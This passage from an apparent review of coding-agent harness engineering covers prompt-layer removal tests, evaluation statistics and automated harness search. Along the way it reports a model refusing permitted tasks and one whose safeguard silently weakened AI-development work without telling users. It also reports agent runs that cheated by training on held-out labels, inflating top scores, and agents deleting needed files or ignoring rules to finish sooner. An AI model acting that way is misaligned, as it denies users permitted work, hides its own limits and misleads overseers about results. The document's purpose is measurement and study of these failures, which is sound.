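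*Agents' Last Exam* offers a less direct comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did entirely by itself and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. These were different tasks, and the second group may have been harder. According to the article, the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, but the combined pass rate of 22.0% implies only about 15%.

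Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on its own tasks. Fable 5 refused 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. On the 917 that both completed, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. If the refusals counted as zero, Fable 5's average would fall to about 90.3, so even a refusal rate below 3% could cancel out a small advantage.

A drop in a model's ability is harder to deal with if the user doesn't know about it. Willison describes a safeguard in Fable 5 that made the model less effective at some AI development work without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but is still more likely than Opus 5 to trigger the safeguards.

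### Enforcing rules in software

In November 2026, Vaykhansky and Shaket of Red Hat argued in *Agent harness engineering: Separating model capabilities from enforcement* that permissions, sandboxing and policy "must be enforced as infrastructure", even as models take over other functions of the harness. Elsewhere, Red Hat says a language model "cannot negotiate with" limits set by the operating system. Mehta and Agarwal (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, reach a similar conclusion from a year of running Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. They assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing and that a prompt can't guarantee it won't.

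This argument is strong for actions that must never happen, because compaction can remove a written prohibition and the model can fail to follow one that remains.

Software can enforce only limits that someone can define in advance, such as a folder, a server or a type of command. It can't easily determine whether "clean up old branches" includes branches that colleagues share. Auto mode's classifier has the same problem. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. Software also applies a badly written rule every time, whereas a model that reads the same rule as text may detect that it doesn't fit and request clarification.

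Mehta and Agarwal would keep human approval for irreversible actions with serious consequences. They argue that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. Each prompt might also get more attention if there were fewer of them. But even early in a session, the paid testers rejected only about 17% of the dangerous commands, which gives some reason to doubt this.

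## How can a harmful layer be found and removed?

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". A team with a long instruction file may want to try the same by taking a layer out, running the same tasks again and comparing the results. Telling a real change from chance is harder, especially with only a few dozen tasks.

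### What vendors have taken out

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives examples of the removed lines. One made "no comments" the default in code, and another banned planning documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic had accepted that these rules would sometimes be wrong, because older models often wrote incorrect comments without them. The new prompt instructs the model to match the surrounding code in naming, style and amount of commenting. Anthropic's staff also read records of their own sessions and found conflicting instructions about documentation within single requests.

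The 80% figure overstates how much Anthropic deleted, because Anthropic moved the instructions on code review and verification into skills and put guidance on using tools in the tool descriptions.

*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) adds that older models still get the full prompt. In it, Cat Wu of Anthropic says that a review of the whole prompt found a few rules that were right only about 90% of the time. For example, an instruction to always verify changes to a website makes little sense when the user wants one word replaced. The team also removed separate search tools, since the model can search from the command line. It kept the file-editing tool mainly because the tool lets the program show each change to the user for approval, a benefit that a test of pass rates alone would have missed.

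Anthropic reports "no measurable loss" but doesn't give scores or the number of tasks, so it may have missed a small loss. Its initial tests of the April 2026 word limits also showed no loss. It found one only after removing prompt lines one at a time and running more evaluations. Wu told Willison that the team doesn't have "complete confidence" that a given prompt change improves the output.

In a passage Willison quotes from its GPT-5.6 guide, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut tokens by 41–66% in a sample of internal runs. The passage gives no sample size. *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) describes OpenAI's method as running evaluations first, removing old instructions gradually, and adding back only the smallest instruction that fixes a measured drop in performance.

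Which lines to remove depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that older prompts often prescribe too much of the process, because earlier models needed more help. For Codex models, OpenAI recommends removing requests for upfront plans and status updates, because they can make the model stop before it finishes. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggests revisiting instructions like "be concise", since the model already writes more concisely.

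Developers can also reintroduce the kind of restriction they removed. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), Anthropic cut the prompt from 188 lines to 169 in September 2025 and replaced a strict limit of four lines per answer with general guidance. Seven months later it added the stricter word limits that it had to withdraw after four days.

### A removal test, step by step

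Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book-length review of research and practice, recommends most of the following steps:

1. Decide what size of difference would matter, such as a 5-point loss in pass rate or a 10% saving, before running anything.
2. Fix the model version, its effort setting, the harness version, the prompts, the tool permissions and the tests. Turn off automatic updates. If the provider offers no fixed model version, run both setups over the same days.
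3. Collect tasks from the team's own past work, each with the code as it then stood and tests the agent can't see. Include tasks that the suspect layer applies to.
4. Run the unchanged setup twice, and count the tasks that passed only once.
5. Remove one layer, including any copies of it elsewhere, and run the same tasks.
6. Compare the two setups task by task on success, cost and number of steps.
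7. Repeat any apparent gain or loss with fresh runs, then test each other model the team uses.

Claude Code's prompt once had three copies of the rule about reading a file before editing it. Somebody who deleted one copy would probably see no change and might wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect. A test result also holds only for the setup in which it was obtained. For example, a search tool may help only because another component shortens its output.

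A team also needs to check that the agent used the layer. In Jarmak's own benchmark, an agent worked on one task for 41 turns without calling the tool under test, so that task couldn't be used to judge the tool. The team should decide how to exclude such tasks before it sees which setup did better.

Starting with a large piece is usually quicker than starting with a single line. A team can remove the whole instruction file, then try versions with only the build commands or only the rules against specific mistakes. If removing a long file helps, the team can replace it with irrelevant text of the same length to see whether length was the problem. Testing 20 lines separately at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if none of the lines had any effect, which is why the last step uses fresh runs.

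### How many tasks does it take?

Suppose a share f of n tasks changes outcome between two runs of the same setup. For each task, the difference between the runs is +1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of √f. The standard error of the difference in pass rate is therefore about √(f/n).

Liu and Han found that a rerun changed 13% of outcomes on hard tasks. At that rate (f = 0.13), the standard error is 1.7 points for 445 tasks and 5.4 points for 45. A measured difference has to be at least about two standard errors to be significant. A real effect of that size produces a significant result only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. To produce one 80% of the time, the real effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or about 5 points with 445 tasks. With 45 tasks, even an effect of about 10 points would be significant only half the time.

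The formula overstates how well small sets detect differences. Of 45 tasks, only about six change outcome between runs. If all six favour the same setup, the p-value is 0.03, but if only five change and all favour the same setup, it is 0.06, which isn't significant. By Liu and Han's exact calculation, a difference must therefore be 13 points, not the formula's 10, for 45 tasks to detect it half the time.

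The next table shows roughly how many attempts each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

| Real difference in pass rate | 7% of tasks change on a rerun | 13% change | 22% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 220 | 410 | 690 |
| 3 points | 610 | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| 2 points | 1,400 | 2,500 | 4,300 |
| 1 point | 5,500 | 10,000 | 17,000 |

The 7% column fits DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Liu and Han's easier tasks, where reruns changed 6% to 8% of outcomes. The 22% column fits the weaker models in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses, with two settings for the randomness of the model's word choice, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation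 was 1.5 points, which implies that about 22% of tasks changed outcome from one run to another. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Turning the randomness setting down to zero didn't make the runs identical. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then phrased the next sentence differently. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and fixed the problem. Someone comparing two prompts on that task could easily have mistaken this kind of variation for an effect of the prompts.

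Repeated attempts at the same tasks reduce this noise about as well as new tasks do. Nine runs of 45 tasks are roughly as precise as one run of 405 tasks, but the result applies only to those 45 tasks.

Comparing setups on even one task can take many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked six combinations of agent and model to improve a program that predicts late flights, running each combination 52 times. They scored each result by the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

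In the same study, keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules, chosen on data separate from the final test, improved the typical result by 0.0081. Three runs are too few to choose a harness, but they can be enough for a team to get a better program from the harness it already has.

### What a team with few tasks can do

Large changes in cost show up sooner than changes in pass rate. Liu and Han tested GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview on 45 tasks and found that the three harnesses ranked in the same order by cost in both runs. A few very long attempts can dominate an average, so it is better to compare cost and number of steps task by task. It also helps to check how much of the input comes from the cache. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job on the same model cost $0.08 in the Pi harness and $1.86 in Claude Code at list prices, mostly because much less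 of Claude Code's input came from the cache.

Reading the records of a few runs, both successful and failed, can reveal causes that don't show up in the scores. In the flight study, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on labels meant for checking the result, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A harness change that encouraged such cheating would have looked like an improvement.

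A team can search for contradictions without running any tests, by having a model flag possible conflicts and a person check them. The team can also look for lines that read like commands but only record how the code looked when somebody wrote them, such as "use print for progress messages". Xu and Wu identify this as a common trap. If a line describes the code and expresses no decision, the team can usually delete it and let the agent read the code. The team then doesn't need to add a sentence on whether the file or the code takes precedence.

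A rule against one specific mistake can be tested in far fewer attempts on a task that invites the mistake. Suppose a rule forbids editing files that another program generates. If an agent without the rule makes this mistake in one ordinary task out of 100, a team would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. On a task where editing the generated file is the quickest fix, the agent might do it half the time. Ten clean attempts with the rule would be strong evidence that it works, since the chance of ten in a row without it is about one in a thousand. If the agent never makes the mistake on this task without the rule, the rule may be unnecessary for this model.

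### Does a rule justify its permanent cost?

Jarmak argues that a team should start from the assumption that an instruction file may not help, and keep standing text only if its benefit justifies the permanent burden. Jarmak bases this on experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues and by Khatri, which found no reliable gain in correct work. Agents can follow an instruction perfectly without solving more tasks, so evidence that they follow it isn't enough to justify keeping it. Like Gloaguen and colleagues, Jarmak would keep mainly what a capable agent can't easily find out for itself, including warnings about specific mistakes.

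Resending a rule, like resending a whole instruction file, costs very little compared with the extra work it can trigger. Jarmak therefore recommends measuring the cost per completed task as well as the length of the file.

Few teams can meet the proposal's standard of proof. Testing on 45 tasks can't show whether most lines help or hurt, so a team will delete nearly all of them if it requires proof of benefit, including some that raise the pass rate by 3 points, and keep nearly all of them if it requires proof of harm. It makes more sense to decide by the consequences of a wrong choice. A general tip on style can go, because the team can restore it after a few bad reviews. A ban on touching the live database should stay even if no test has shown a benefit. Jarmak makes a similar exception for rare, destructive failures, but asks for a specific account of the danger and a test that the agent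 complies.

A ban that serious shouldn't depend on text alone. McMillan points out that an instruction file has no built-in way to confirm that anyone followed it, so a violation may go unnoticed. The best place for a rule depends on what it takes to detect one:

| A violation is visible in | Example | Where the rule belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the code | A forbidden import or a missing comment | A linter |
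| What the program does | Money rounded incorrectly | A test |
| A command the agent is about to run | Deleting the live database | A permission setting or a hook that blocks it |
| Nothing a program can easily check | Discussing a design before starting | The instruction file |

*ContextCov* (2026) gives an example from VS Code, whose instruction file forbids one component from using another's storage keys. The paper distinguishes agents that overlook a rule from agents that ignore it to copy nearby code or finish sooner. A reminder may help with oversights, but an automatic check catches both kinds of violation. Once the check works, the team can delete the rule from the instruction file and see whether agents waste many steps on rejected attempts. If they do, a short version may be worth restoring.

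For rules that remain as text, Jarmak recommends recording an owner, a reason, the failure the rule should prevent, an event that prompts a review, and a condition for deleting the rule. For example, an entry might name the engineer who runs the code generator, the incident in which an agent edited its output, and the date of the next review. The team would review the rule early if the generator or the model changed, and delete the rule once a check rejected such edits. Nobody has tested whether this record-keeping improves agents' work, but it gives somebody a reason to look at old rules, which the ratchet habit doesn't.

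A short script can automate part of the review by checking counts, paths and commands, while a person judges whether the rules still make sense. Jarmak found a file with 35 rules whose heading still gave the count as 29, and no mechanism that would have caught the error.

### Letting an agent rewrite the harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole cycle of changing a harness and testing the result. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, gets a folder with the code, scores and full run records of every harness tried so far. The agent looks for the causes of failures and writes a new version. Software runs that version on a set of tasks and adds the results to the folder. A typical search tries about 60 versions over 20 rounds.

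On a text-classification problem, the best version reached 56.7% accuracy when the agent could read the run records and 41.3% when it had only the code and scores. This supports the advice to read the records even when a team has too few tasks for a reliable comparison.

In one test, an agent searched for a better harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its first two new versions fixed apparent bugs but added instructions to clean up at the end of a task, and the pass rate fell from 64.4% to 58.9% and 57.8%. The agent concluded that the cleanup instructions had led the model to delete files the task still needed. When it removed the instructions and kept the bug fixes, the rate recovered to 63.3%. The percentages fit about 90 attempts per version, so the drops amount to five or six attempts and could be due to chance. The run records are stronger evidence for the agent's explanation than the scores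 are.

After six versions in a row scored below the original, the agent instead added a step that runs one command before the model starts and puts a summary of the computer into the prompt, including the installed languages and the contents of the main folder. This saved the model a few steps of looking around and helped on 7 of the 89 tasks. The addition takes about 80 lines of code and supplies facts the model couldn't have known, without restricting how the model works.

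Lee and colleagues report a final pass rate of 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness the search started from. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the rates were 37.6% and 33.7%. The gain with Opus is about one and a half tasks out of 89. The search also selected the winning harness using the same 89 tasks that were used for the final score, which favours versions that were lucky on those tasks. The researchers checked the harness for copied answers, but that check can't remove the effect of luck.

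The best evidence that a result can carry over to other models comes from mathematics. Lee and colleagues used one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find a better way of retrieving solved problems as examples, then tried it on 200 new problems. It improved accuracy by 1.6 to 8.7 points for that model and four others not used in the search. The average gain was 4.7 points over no retrieval, but only 1.3 over a standard retrieval method. Lee and colleagues didn't test the winning coding harness on new coding tasks.

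It is less certain that a new harness's gains carry over to new kinds of task. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness independently and measured how often a model solved each task and whether it solved it at least once in many attempts. On a legal dataset, the new harness raised the average success rate by 25 points, but it raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts by only 3 points. Most of the gain came from succeeding more consistently on tasks the model could already sometimes solve, which is still valuable to a programmer who wants one attempt to work.

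Kim and colleagues tested the harness on three new text-classification datasets. With one attempt, it did slightly better than the original on two of them, but with 64 attempts it did 6 to 11 points worse on all three. One cause was a rule in its code that chose a prompt by the number and length of the possible labels. The rule suited legal cases, which can have several charges, so the prompt it chose allowed several answers. On a set of banking questions with exactly one right label each, the model sometimes gave two and lost the point. A team would therefore need to run the same removal test on an automatically found harness before using it for different work.
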